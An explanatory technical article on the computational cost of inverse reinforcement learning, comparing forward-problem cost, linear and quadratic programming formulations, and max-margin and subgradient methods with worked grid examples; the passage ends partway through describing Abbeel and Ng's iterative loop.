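# The computational cost of inverse reinforcement learning

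## What inverse reinforcement learning computes and where the cost arises

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually recordings of a skilled person (the "expert"). A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and so expresses what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm computes behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem and three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list helicopter aerobatics, the prediction of taxi routes and the modelling of pedestrians among its later uses. Economists had been working on much the same problem under another name. Kang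 (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard econometric model of choices over time, used for instance to infer workers' preferences from the jobs they take, coincides with one common form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because people can often do a task without being able to say what they are optimising. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb and avoids changing lanes too often, but has never assigned weights to these goals. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this as their reason for learning the reward from demonstrations.

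Most inverse reinforcement learning methods guess a reward, find the best behaviour under it, compare that behaviour with the expert's, and revise the guess. This takes a lot of computation because finding the best behaviour for a given reward, called the forward problem, is a whole reinforcement learning task that they must repeat for every new guess.

### A grid of nine cells

An agent stands in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid and can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere.

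This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states (the nine cells), a set of actions (the four moves), transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting state, a reward R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value from a state is the expected total discounted reward the agent collects by following it from there.

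With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the corner collects a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1−0.9) = 10. The best achievable value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away, and 6.561 in the opposite corner, four steps away. The quantity 1/(1−γ) also gives a rough horizon, the number of steps ahead that matter, which is 10 here and 100 when γ = 0.99.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

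Now suppose an observer knows everything about the grid except the reward. The observer watches the agent walk from the bottom left through the centre cell to the top right and stay there, and tries to infer the reward from this behaviour.

A reward of zero everywhere is one solution, since it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Doubling the true reward or adding the same constant to every cell also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Potential shaping gives a less obvious family of solutions. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum along any path, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels with the −Φ(s′) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial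 Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof of this and characterises all the transformations that leave optimal policies unchanged.

The nine-cell example has another ambiguity, which does not depend on any transformation. If standing in the centre also earns a reward c, then from the centre, walking on to the corner is worth c + 8.1, while moving in and out of the centre forever is worth c/(1−0.81) = c/0.19. The two are equal at c = 1.9, so the observed walk is optimal for any c from 0 to 1.9. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent is indifferent to the centre or likes it more than the corner.

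More demonstrations do not, in general, determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much of it stays undetermined even when the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly. The paper assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who earns a bonus for randomness and so takes better actions more often without always taking the best. Such a policy reveals more than a deterministic one, because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries. The policy fixes n × (k−1) of them, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, which leaves n free numbers, one per state. On the small grid, 9 of the 36 entries stay undetermined however long the observer watches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to much more general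 state and action spaces. It finds that with fixed dynamics, the remaining freedom consists of potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert never encounters.

Changing the environment does help. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. In the nine-cell example, if the top right corner is walled off, an agent with c = 0 has no reward left to pursue, while an agent with c = 1 heads for the centre, so two rewards that were indistinguishable before now produce different behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that even within one environment, outside trivial cases, two rewards can share all their optimal policies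 and still rank the remaining policies differently.

An inverse method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and applying that rule is part of its computation.

### Linear rewards, and matching the expert

Most of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write φ(s) for a list of k numbers describing state s (in driving: which lane the car is in, whether it has just hit something) and w for a list of k unknown weights. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), the sum of each weight times its feature. For a policy π, the value is then

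E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π]

= w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights w, so computing it once is enough to evaluate the policy under any weights.

On the small grid, let the first feature mark the corner and the second the centre. The walk through the centre reaches the centre at step 2 and the corner at step 4, so μ = (6.561, 0.81). A walk round the edge has μ = (6.561, 0). With weights (1, 0), the two walks have equal value. With (1, 0.1), the centre walk is worth 0.081 more, and with (1, −0.1) it is worth 0.081 less. If the corner's weight is 1, seeing the agent walk through the centre therefore rules out a negative weight on the centre, but does not determine the size of a small positive one.

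A policy that nearly matches the expert's feature expectations performs nearly as well as the expert, even if the learner never finds out what the expert wanted. Abbeel and Ng show this for a computed policy π whose feature expectations are within distance ε of the expert's. For any reward weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the two policies' values differ by |w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)|, which is at most the length of w times ε, and hence at most ε. The bound holds for every such w, including the true one, so there is no need to identify the true w. Abbeel and Ng state that their method may never recover the expert's reward.

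Whether that is good enough depends on what the reward is for. A robot that will work in the environment where the expert demonstrated only needs to match the expert's performance. An economist who wants to predict behaviour under a new policy, or an engineer who wants to use the reward on a different machine, needs the reward itself, or at least the part of it that matters in the new setting. The right measure of error also depends on the purpose. Arora and Doshi consider the numerical distance between the learned and true rewards a poor measure, since rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy. They prefer to measure how much value is lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. Experimenters can compute this loss only in tests where they know the true reward.

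### Value iteration and its price

The classic way to solve the forward problem when the transition probabilities are known is value iteration. Start with a guess V(s) = 0 for every state. Then sweep through the states and replace each V(s) by

R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

that is, the reward here plus the discounted value of the best next move, judged by the previous guess. Repeat until the numbers settle, and in each state take the action that attains the maximum. This last choice is the greedy policy.

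On the nine cells, the first sweep gives the corner a value of 1 and every other cell 0. The second gives the corner 1.9 and its neighbours 0.9. Value spreads outward one cell per sweep. After four sweeps the greedy policy is right in every cell, although the corner's estimate is only 3.439 and its true value is 10. Getting all the estimates to within 0.01 takes 66 sweeps. Kaelbling (1996), in *Value Iteration*, notes that in practice the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged. Worst-case sweep counts are therefore somewhat pessimistic.

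With S states and A actions, a sweep covers every combination of state, action and next state, which takes on the order of S²A operations. If each action can lead to only a few states, say b, the sum can leave out next states with zero probability. The number of operations then drops to the order of S·A·b, which is linear in the number of states.

Each sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the starting error is at most 1/(1−γ), so after k sweeps it is at most γᵏ/(1−γ). This falls below ε once k reaches ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ). The greedy policy can be further from optimal than the value estimates are. RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound*, a set of lecture notes, proves that if the values are within ε of optimal, the policy falls short of optimal by at most 2γε/(1−γ). Setting ε = δ(1−γ)/(2γ) therefore guarantees a policy within δ of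 optimal. This only enlarges the logarithm, so the number of sweeps grows logarithmically with 1/δ but slightly faster than linearly with the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

For entropy-regularised experts, a soft version of the update replaces the maximum with a smooth function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Kang shows that the soft update shrinks errors by the same factor per sweep as the standard update, so the sweep count has the same form.

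A better algorithm cannot avoid the S²A scaling if the transition probabilities are given as a full table. RL Theory gives a construction in which each action leads with certainty to a single good or bad state, and the only way to find out which is to search a row of the table for its one non-zero entry. For some problems of this kind, any method that guarantees a near-optimal policy must read on the order of S²A entries. The bound does not apply when the environment is described in another way, such as by a list of likely successors or a simulator.

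### The accounting

Arora and Doshi reduce many inverse methods to a common loop: solve the decision process under the current reward, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, update the reward, repeat. The update is the reward step. One reward step together with the forward computation it calls for makes a round, and the running time is

total time = rounds × (forward problem + reward step).

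They judge that the forward problem accounts for most of the computation in each round. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* also argues that running reinforcement learning at every iteration makes these algorithms extremely computationally demanding in large domains, and it proposes skipping reward learning altogether.

Data need a separate account, because an hour of a pilot's time does not convert into processor operations. Three kinds matter:

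- An expert trajectory is one recorded run of the expert. Villin and colleagues observe that a robotics lab can change an object's mass or friction cheaply, whereas each demonstration takes a skilled human operator.
- An environment transition is a single step, a state, an action and the state that followed, which a learner can gather from the world or a simulator without the expert.
- A preference query asks a person which of two behaviours is better. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) works under a limited budget of such questions, and mentions ratings, rankings and physical corrections as other forms of supervision.

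"Sample complexity" can refer to any of the three, and a method that is frugal with one may be lavish with another.

### The sum for a larger grid

A grid of 128 × 128 cells, the size Abbeel and Ng used in their experiments, has S = 16,384 states. In this example there are four actions and γ = 0.99. A move fails 30% of the time and goes in a random direction, so each action has at most four possible outcomes. A sparse sweep takes 16,384 × 4 × 4 = 262,144 multiplications.

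Values on this grid can be as high as 100. For a policy within δ = 1 of optimal, ε ≈ 0.00505 and the bound is 100 × ln(19,800), or 990 sweeps.

| | Sparse transitions | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 262,144 | 1.07 × 10⁹ |
| One forward solution (990 sweeps) | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Thirty rounds | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |

Computing the feature expectations of each new policy adds perhaps a quarter to the sparse figures, because it takes similar sweeps but with one action per state instead of four. The reward step adds very little. With 64 features, the simplest updates take a few hundred multiplications, compared with 260 million for the forward solution that each update triggers.

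Tightening δ a hundredfold, to 0.01, increases the number of sweeps only from 990 to 1,450. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, with the same relative accuracy, increases it from 990 to about 12,200.

The calculations so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. If the learner can only query a simulator, RL Theory gives a worst-case requirement of about S·A/((1−γ)³δ²) transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For this grid with δ = 1, that is 6.6 × 10¹⁰ transitions, about 250 times the number of multiplications in a sparse forward solution.

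A modern processor can do the grid's eight billion multiplications in seconds, but problems with more detailed states can take far more, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. The grid has only two such quantities, a row and a column. A robot arm described by six quantities at 128 levels each has 4.4 × 10¹² states. Even if every action still had only four outcomes, the same thirty rounds would take 2 × 10¹⁸ multiplications.

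## Recovering a reward by linear and quadratic programming

The calculation for the 128 × 128 grid included almost no computation for the reward step. That is right for some inverse methods and badly wrong for others, because the optimisation that picks the reward can grow with the number of features (64 here) or the number of states (16,384).

Many methods choose the reward by solving a linear or quadratic program. A linear program maximises a linear function of unknowns subject to linear equalities and inequalities. A quadratic program keeps the linear constraints but has a quadratic objective. Standard solvers find the global optimum of linear programs and convex quadratic programs, so two people with the same data and settings reach the same optimal value.

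### The condition for a known policy to be optimal

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. Write R for the list of S unknown rewards, P for the S × S table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert, and Pₐ for the same table when it takes action a everywhere. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γPV, and solving for V gives

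V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when the agent starts from another.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays: in every state, taking some other action once and then returning to the policy must do no better than following it throughout. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is PV ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

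(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Everything to the left of R is known, so these are S(A−1) linear inequalities in S unknowns. Their solutions form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. Checking whether a reward belongs to this set does not require solving a forward problem.

To choose one reward from this set, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and that are zero in most states. Their program maximises

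Σₛ minₐ [(P − Pₐ)V](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to |R(s)| ≤ Rmax. The first sum is the margin, taken over the actions the expert did not choose. The second is a penalty that pushes small rewards to zero. Without the bound Rmax, doubling a reward would double its margin and the program would have no maximum.

### Two states by hand

Suppose there are two states, the agent can stay or switch, and γ = 0.9. The expert switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. The values are V(2) = 10R₂ and V(1) = R₁ + 9R₂.

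In state 1 the alternative is to stay, so optimality requires V(2) ≥ V(1), which simplifies to R₂ ≥ R₁. In state 2 the alternative is to go back, and that gives the same inequality. The margin is R₂ − R₁ in each state. With Rmax = 1 the program is therefore

maximise 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|).

Raising R₂ one unit above zero adds 2 to the objective and subtracts a penalty of λ, and so does lowering R₁ one unit below zero. If λ is below 2, the solution is R = (−1, 1), or (0, 1) if the observer knows that rewards cannot be negative. If λ is above 2, the solution is (0, 0).

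The true reward might be (0.3, 0.4). The behaviour shows only that state 2 is at least as good as state 1. The extreme values in the solution come from the objective and the bound.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that a threshold like the one at λ = 2 always exists, beyond which the zero reward is optimal, and give a formula for it based on the slope of the margin at zero. They suggest setting λ just below the threshold to obtain the sparsest useful reward. Their code searches for that value by bisection and solves the program again at each trial, so narrowing an interval of width 10 to 0.01 requires solving it ten times.

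### How large the program gets

The minimum over actions in the objective is not linear. The usual remedy is to replace the minimum in each state with a new variable, constrained to be no larger than any of the gaps over which the minimum is taken. Zhu and colleagues count 2SA inequalities in the resulting program: S(A−1) for optimality, another S(A−1) for the margin, and 2S for the bounds on R. The 128 × 128 grid with four actions therefore requires 131,072 inequalities.

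The matrix inverse is a bigger computational problem than the number of constraints. Because 30% of moves on this grid go astray, the agent can eventually reach any cell from any other, so every entry of (I − γP)⁻¹ is non-zero. Computing the inverse directly takes on the order of S³ = 4.4 × 10¹² multiplications, about 560 times the 7.8 × 10⁹ estimated earlier for thirty complete rounds with sparse transitions, even though each of those rounds solves the forward problem and this method never does. The optimality and margin constraints then contain 98,304 × 16,384 = 1.6 × 10⁹ numbers, or 13 gigabytes in double precision.

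Much of this computational load comes from how the program is written. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version that treats the expert's state values as variables, so it needs no inverse. If Ng and Russell's program also treats V as variables, V = R + γPV becomes another set of constraints, each linking a cell to its few neighbours. The constraints then contain about half a million non-zero numbers instead of 1.6 billion, although the solver still has to handle tens of thousands of variables.

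Features also reduce the computation. If R = w·φ, then V is a weighted sum of 64 value functions, one per feature, which take 64 evaluations of the expert's policy to compute. At 990 sweeps each, that is about 4.2 × 10⁹ multiplications, a thousandth of the number needed for the inverse, and the reward now has only 64 unknowns. Ng and Russell's second algorithm uses features for very large or infinite state spaces. According to Brown University's (2024) course slides, the algorithm imposes the inequalities only at a sample of states. It also replaces strict optimality with a penalty, since there may be no weights on the chosen features under which the expert is optimal.

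Both algorithms need the expert's action in every state, or at least in every sampled state, and recordings of an expert seldom include all of these actions. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from a finite set of trajectories. The Brown University slides describe it as neither very practical nor efficient, but an important first step.

### The max-margin program

Abbeel and Ng also start from trajectories. They estimate the expert's feature expectations μ(E) and look for weights under which the expert beats every policy on a list, π₀ to πᵢ₋₁, by as much as possible:

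maximise t subject to w·μ(E) ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for each j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

The list grows by one policy per round, because the method solves the forward problem under each new w and adds the result.

The bound on w keeps the margin finite, as Rmax did before. This bound is on the 2-norm, the ordinary length of the vector, so the permitted weights form a ball. A ball has no flat faces, so no finite set of linear inequalities can describe it, and the problem is not a linear program. If the bound were on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the region would have flat faces and the problem could be written as a linear program.

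Abbeel and Ng call their problem a quadratic program. Strictly, its objective is linear and the only quadratic part is a constraint, but rescaling puts it into the standard form. Suppose the best margin t is positive, and divide w by t. The expert now wins by at least 1 against every listed policy, and the length of the new vector is 1/t. Maximising t is therefore the same as solving

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·(μ(E) − μ(πⱼ)) ≥ 1 for each j.

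This is the problem solved in training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of labelled points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the listed policies.

In the nine-cell grid, the expert walks through the centre to the corner, with feature expectations (6.561, 0.81) for corner and centre. Suppose the list of policies holds only the walk round the edge, with feature expectations (6.561, 0). The two walks differ only in the centre feature, so the program puts all the weight on it, giving w = (0, 1) and t = 0.81. This reward does not explain the expert, because an agent maximising it would step in and out of the centre forever, with feature expectations (0, 4.263). Adding that policy to the list changes the solution to w = (0.545, 0.839) and t = 0.68. The centre is now worth 1.54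 times as much as the corner, and the expert's walk is optimal for any ratio from 0 to 1.9.

The program has k + 1 variables, the weights and t, and one linear constraint per listed policy, plus the norm bound. With 64 features and 30 policies, it has 65 variables and 30 linear constraints, regardless of the number of states. A general solver does on the order of 65³ (about 275,000) multiplications per iteration and typically needs a few dozen iterations, for a total of perhaps 10⁷ multiplications. One forward solution takes 2.6 × 10⁸, so eliminating the reward step would shorten each round by about 4%.

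A support vector machine can be solved with few unknowns even when there are very many features, because its equivalent dual form has one unknown per constraint instead of one per feature. With 16,384 features (one for each cell) and 30 policies, setting up the dual takes about 15 million multiplications and leaves the solver with 30 unknowns.

### Maximum Margin Planning

A mobile robot crossing open country typically has one system that describes each cell of a map by features such as slope and vegetation, and another that finds the lowest-cost path. Engineers used to hand-tune the costs that connect the two systems, adjusting them as they watched the robot. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learned these costs from example routes, which could come from several maps with different starting points and goals.

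Each example i has its own decision process and a loss function Lᵢ(π), which measures how far a route π departs from the example. The simplest loss counts the cells that π visits and the example does not. The method looks for small weights w under which

w·μᵢ(E) + ζᵢ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every policy π.

The example route must score better than each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. The slack variable ζᵢ allows violations of this constraint but adds a penalty to the objective ½‖w‖².

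With four actions and 16,384 cells there are 4 to the power of 16,384 deterministic policies, so nobody can list these constraints. It is enough that the inequality holds for whichever policy makes the right-hand side largest, and a set of values can stand in for that policy. Suppose the numbers vᵢ(s) satisfy

vᵢ(s) ≥ reward + loss + Σ p(s′|s, a) vᵢ(s′) for every state and action,

with any discount absorbed into the probabilities. Then vᵢ(s) is at least as large as the best total of reward and loss that any policy can collect from s. If the example's total plus its slack is at least vᵢ at the starting state, it is at least as large as the total of every policy. The solver is free to choose vᵢ as low as these inequalities allow, so the replacement loses nothing.

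The resulting quadratic program has a manageable form but is large. Its variables are the weights, the slacks, and a value for every state of every example, and it has a constraint for every state and action of every example. With 64 features and twenty examples on 128 × 128 maps, it has 327,764 variables and 1,310,740 constraints. Abbeel and Ng's program is small because the forward problem is solved outside it, whereas solving this one means solving twenty forward problems together with the reward. Ratliff and colleagues observe that solving the program is at least as hard as solving a single decision process by linear programming, which is often slower than using a purpose-built planner. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, they call a direct solution intractable in practice.

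### Replacing the program with a planner

Their alternative starts from the slacks. At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as its constraint forces it to be:

ζᵢ = maxπ [w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢ(E).

Substituting this into the objective removes the constraints and leaves a function of w alone, here in its simplest form:

c(w) = average over i of { maxπ [w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢ(E) } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

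The function is convex, since a maximum of linear functions is convex, but it has kinks where two policies tie for the maximum, and at a kink there is no gradient. A subgradient takes its place: any vector g such that c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for all w′. For a maximum of linear functions, the slope of whichever one is largest at w will do. Let πᵢ* be the best policy for example i when the agent collects both the reward and the loss. Then

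g = average over i of { μᵢ(πᵢ*) − μᵢ(E) } + λw,

and each step replaces w by w − αg for some step size α. The algorithm needs one call to a planner per example per step, and a subtraction of feature totals.

Take a map with two routes. The expert's runs over six road cells, and the alternative crosses four cells of grass. Route planners work with costs, or negative rewards, so let every cell cost 1 at first, with a loss of 1 for each grass cell. The expert's route costs 6 and the grass route 4. The loss counts as a discount for the planner, which makes the grass route free, and the planner takes it. With a step size of 0.05, and leaving out the small λ term, the update lowers the cost of road by 0.05 × 6 and raises the cost of grass by 0.05 × 4:

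| Updates so far | Cost of road, grass | Expert's route | Grass route | Grass route less its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.7, 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4, 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1, 1.6 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

After one update, an ordinary planner would follow the road. The updates continue until the road is the better route even with the grass discounted, which provides the margin.

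Ratliff and colleagues prove that with a small constant step size, the bound on the squared distance to the best weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ per step until the weights reach a neighbourhood of the optimum, where progress can stop. With step sizes that decrease as 1/t, the weights converge to the optimum itself, but more slowly. If αλ = 0.01, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 230 steps, or 4,600 planner calls for twenty examples.

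Whether those calls are practical depends on the planner. Value iteration on the noisy grid would take 2.6 × 10⁸ multiplications per call, or 1.2 × 10¹² for all 4,600. If moves always succeed and all costs are positive, the planner can instead be A*, a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid exploring unpromising cells. With a suitable estimate, A* expands each cell at most once. On a map where each cell has eight neighbours, it examines at most 131,072 moves per call, or 6 × 10⁸ for all 4,600. This reduction requires deterministic moves, and the learning algorithm must correct the weights whenever a step would make a cost zero or negative.

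### The experiments of 2006 and 2007

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method with A* on two kinds of map. The first came from a satellite photograph, which they sorted into five colour classes. From a single example route that kept to the road, the method learned costs that led the planner along roads in a separate part of the image. It learned costs that led the planner through the trees when the example route kept to them.

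The second map came from laser readings taken by a helicopter. On held-out areas, the learned routes often matched the expert's, and where they differed they still avoided buildings and grass. A classifier trained on the same examples to predict the next move got 70 to 85% of individual moves right but still produced poor routes, because a route needs a long run of correct moves. Costs fitted to hand-labelled regions also did worse, although the labels gave the learner more information. The paper reports no running time or memory use for these experiments, so its argument against the quadratic program is based on the program's size rather than a timed comparison.

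A year later, *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) reported running times for the same technique on a different task, labelling laser points as ground, shrubbery, tree or building. An earlier team had solved the corresponding quadratic program with CPLEX, a commercial solver, but memory limits restricted them to about 30,000 of 20 million points. On that reduced set, the subgradient method passed CPLEX's best result after 1,950 iterations and about 65 minutes, the same time the earlier team had reported for CPLEX. A variant that also uses curvature information took about 15 minutes. The plain method's advantage was its memory use, which grows only linearly with the number of training points. Most of its running time went into the labelling algorithm it calls at each step, which corresponds to the planner in inverse reinforcement learning.

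An exact planner can be too slow. The 2007 paper proves that if the planner always attains at least a fraction η of the best score, the resulting step is an approximate subgradient. It also bounds the harm done by approximate subgradients, but this bound does not quite apply to the first result because it requires a different kind of approximation. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) extends the method to non-linear costs by fitting a regression at each step, and reports hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving with it.

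Maximum Margin Planning looks for a cost function that makes the planner imitate the examples, whether or not the expert was optimising anything. It does not claim to recover what the expert wanted.

### A prior in place of a margin

In 2011 Qifeng Qiao and Peter Beling returned to the setting where the observer knows the full policy, and changed the rule for choosing a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* they describe the observer's beliefs beforehand by a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. A reward under which the expert is not optimal has probability zero after the observation. The most probable remaining reward solves

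minimise ½(R − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(R − m) subject to (P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R > 0,

with upper and lower bounds on R. This is a quadratic program in the strict sense, and it picks the feasible reward closest to the prior mean. It has S variables, and it inherits the matrix inverse and the need for a complete policy from Ng and Russell.

A weakness appears when the prior mean conflicts with the expert's behaviour, because the solution then lies at the very edge of the feasible set, where the expert's action is barely better than another. In the two-state example, let the prior mean be (0.5, 0.2), with equal and independent uncertainty about the two rewards. The expert's behaviour requires R₂ to exceed R₁, and the nearest point on the boundary of that region is (0.35, 0.35), a constant reward under which every policy is optimal. The strict inequality excludes that point but not points arbitrarily close to it.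 Ng and Russell's margin term pushes the reward away from the boundary.

For incomplete and noisy observations, Qiao and Beling propose a separate model. For each observed state, they use the recorded behaviour, without preference queries, to draw a preference graph with arrows from the actions the expert took to those the expert passed over. An arrow is more probable the more the chosen action's value exceeds the other's. If the expert took several actions in the same state, the model favours rewards that value them equally. A Gaussian process, a prior under which similar states have similar rewards, lets the model predict rewards in states the expert never visited. Finding the most probable reward is still a convex problem, which Newton's method solves. The problem has one unknown per observed state and action, so its size depends on how much the observer has seen.

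The paper's table of timings shows how long ordinary reinforcement learning took to find a good policy once the reward was known, not how long these programs took to solve. On a 30 × 30 grid, that was 75 seconds with the reward from Ng and Russell's method, 64 with the quadratic program and 35 with the Gaussian process. All three rewards led to the expert's policy, so choosing a different, equally valid reward was enough to cut the time for the forward problem by about half. The authors suspect that their rewards give the learner more feedback along the way, much as potential shaping can.

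### A convex program in a few lines of code

Zhu and colleagues revived Ng and Russell's linear program because most later methods solve non-convex problems, and their answers can depend on where the search starts. That is awkward for neuroscientists who infer an animal's reward function and build further analyses on it. They wrote the program in CVXPY, a Python library that accepts an optimisation problem in near-mathematical notation and passes it to a solver. The user supplies the transition tables, the discount factor, λ and Rmax.

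On a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, the program took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor, without exploiting sparsity. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of cells. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every cell, so the disagreements in the other 6% probably come from ties or rounding. The authors believe that other methods generally take minutes on a grid of this size, but they didn't run the comparison.

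The program fails when the expert's goal changes midway. An animal that first seeks water and then returns to its nest may go left and later right from the same place, and often only the zero reward fits both choices. Zhu and colleagues cut the recording into segments with one goal each and solve a separate program for each segment, using only the states visited in it. They drop transitions to other states and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If an action has no transitions left, it leaves the agent where it is.

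They tested this on a 48 × 48 grid where an agent chases a reward that jumps to a new cell whenever the agent reaches it. The recording had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of goal. Each segment took about 9 milliseconds, for a total of 432 milliseconds, and the cell with the highest estimated reward matched the true one. Cutting the recording into segments makes the method fast because an average segment has about 42 actions, so each program covers a few dozen states instead of 2,304.

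The test was favourable because it used known times for the changes of goal, whereas a user would first have to estimate them. Restricting the states also weakens the alternatives to the expert's actions, because an action that would have left the path becomes a random step along it or no step at all. A large reward at the end of the path then readily explains why the expert kept going, and in this task the reward is at the end of the path by construction.

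Other methods handle imperfect demonstrations without cutting them up. The program in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* has a slack variable for each state and action, so the expert can violate an inequality for a penalty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several suboptimal demonstrators and proves that the set of rewards compatible with all of them shrinks as their number grows.

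### When the program is the bottleneck

The sizes below are for the 128 × 128 grid with four actions, 64 features for methods that use features, and twenty examples for Maximum Margin Planning.

| Method | Variables | Constraints | Forward problems outside the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, one reward per state | 32,768 | 131,072 | none |
| Qiao and Beling, quadratic program | 16,384 | 81,920 | none |
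| Abbeel and Ng, thirty policies | 65 | 30 and a norm bound | one per round |
| Ratliff and colleagues, quadratic program | 327,764 | 1,310,740 | none |
| Ratliff and colleagues, subgradient method | 64 | none | twenty per step |

Solving the program is the bottleneck when it has a variable for every state. Zhu and colleagues' 256-cell grid took under two seconds. If the time grows with the cube of the number of cells, a grid with 64 times as many would take the same code about five days and need far more memory than most desktop computers have. Ng and Russell's program is a good choice for a few hundred states, or a few thousand with a sparse formulation, if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state.

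Abbeel and Ng's program is never the bottleneck on problems like these, so a faster solver for it would not help. The subgradient method for Maximum Margin Planning avoids solving an overly large quadratic program, but it has to solve the forward problem thousands of times. It is useful when a planner such as A* can solve each instance in a fraction of a second, or when the quadratic program does not fit in memory.

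## Repeated comparison of the expert with computed policies

On the 128 × 128 grid, Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program takes about 4% of the time in each round, and the forward problem takes most of the rest. The running time of their method therefore depends on how many rounds it needs, and in 2004 they proved an upper limit on that number. Later authors lowered the limit, replaced the rounds with one linear program, or replaced each forward solution with a small update.

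### The loop

The method needs a way to solve the forward problem and an estimate of the expert's feature expectations μ(E). It then runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on a list.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every listed policy by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Solve the forward problem for the reward w·φ.
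5. Compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The policy comparison happens in step 2. It is arithmetic on lists of k numbers, and nobody has to judge any behaviour.

The weights from step 2 give the expert a higher score than every policy on the list. The forward solution is optimal under those weights, so it scores at least as well as the expert. If it scores strictly better, those weights do not explain the expert's behaviour.

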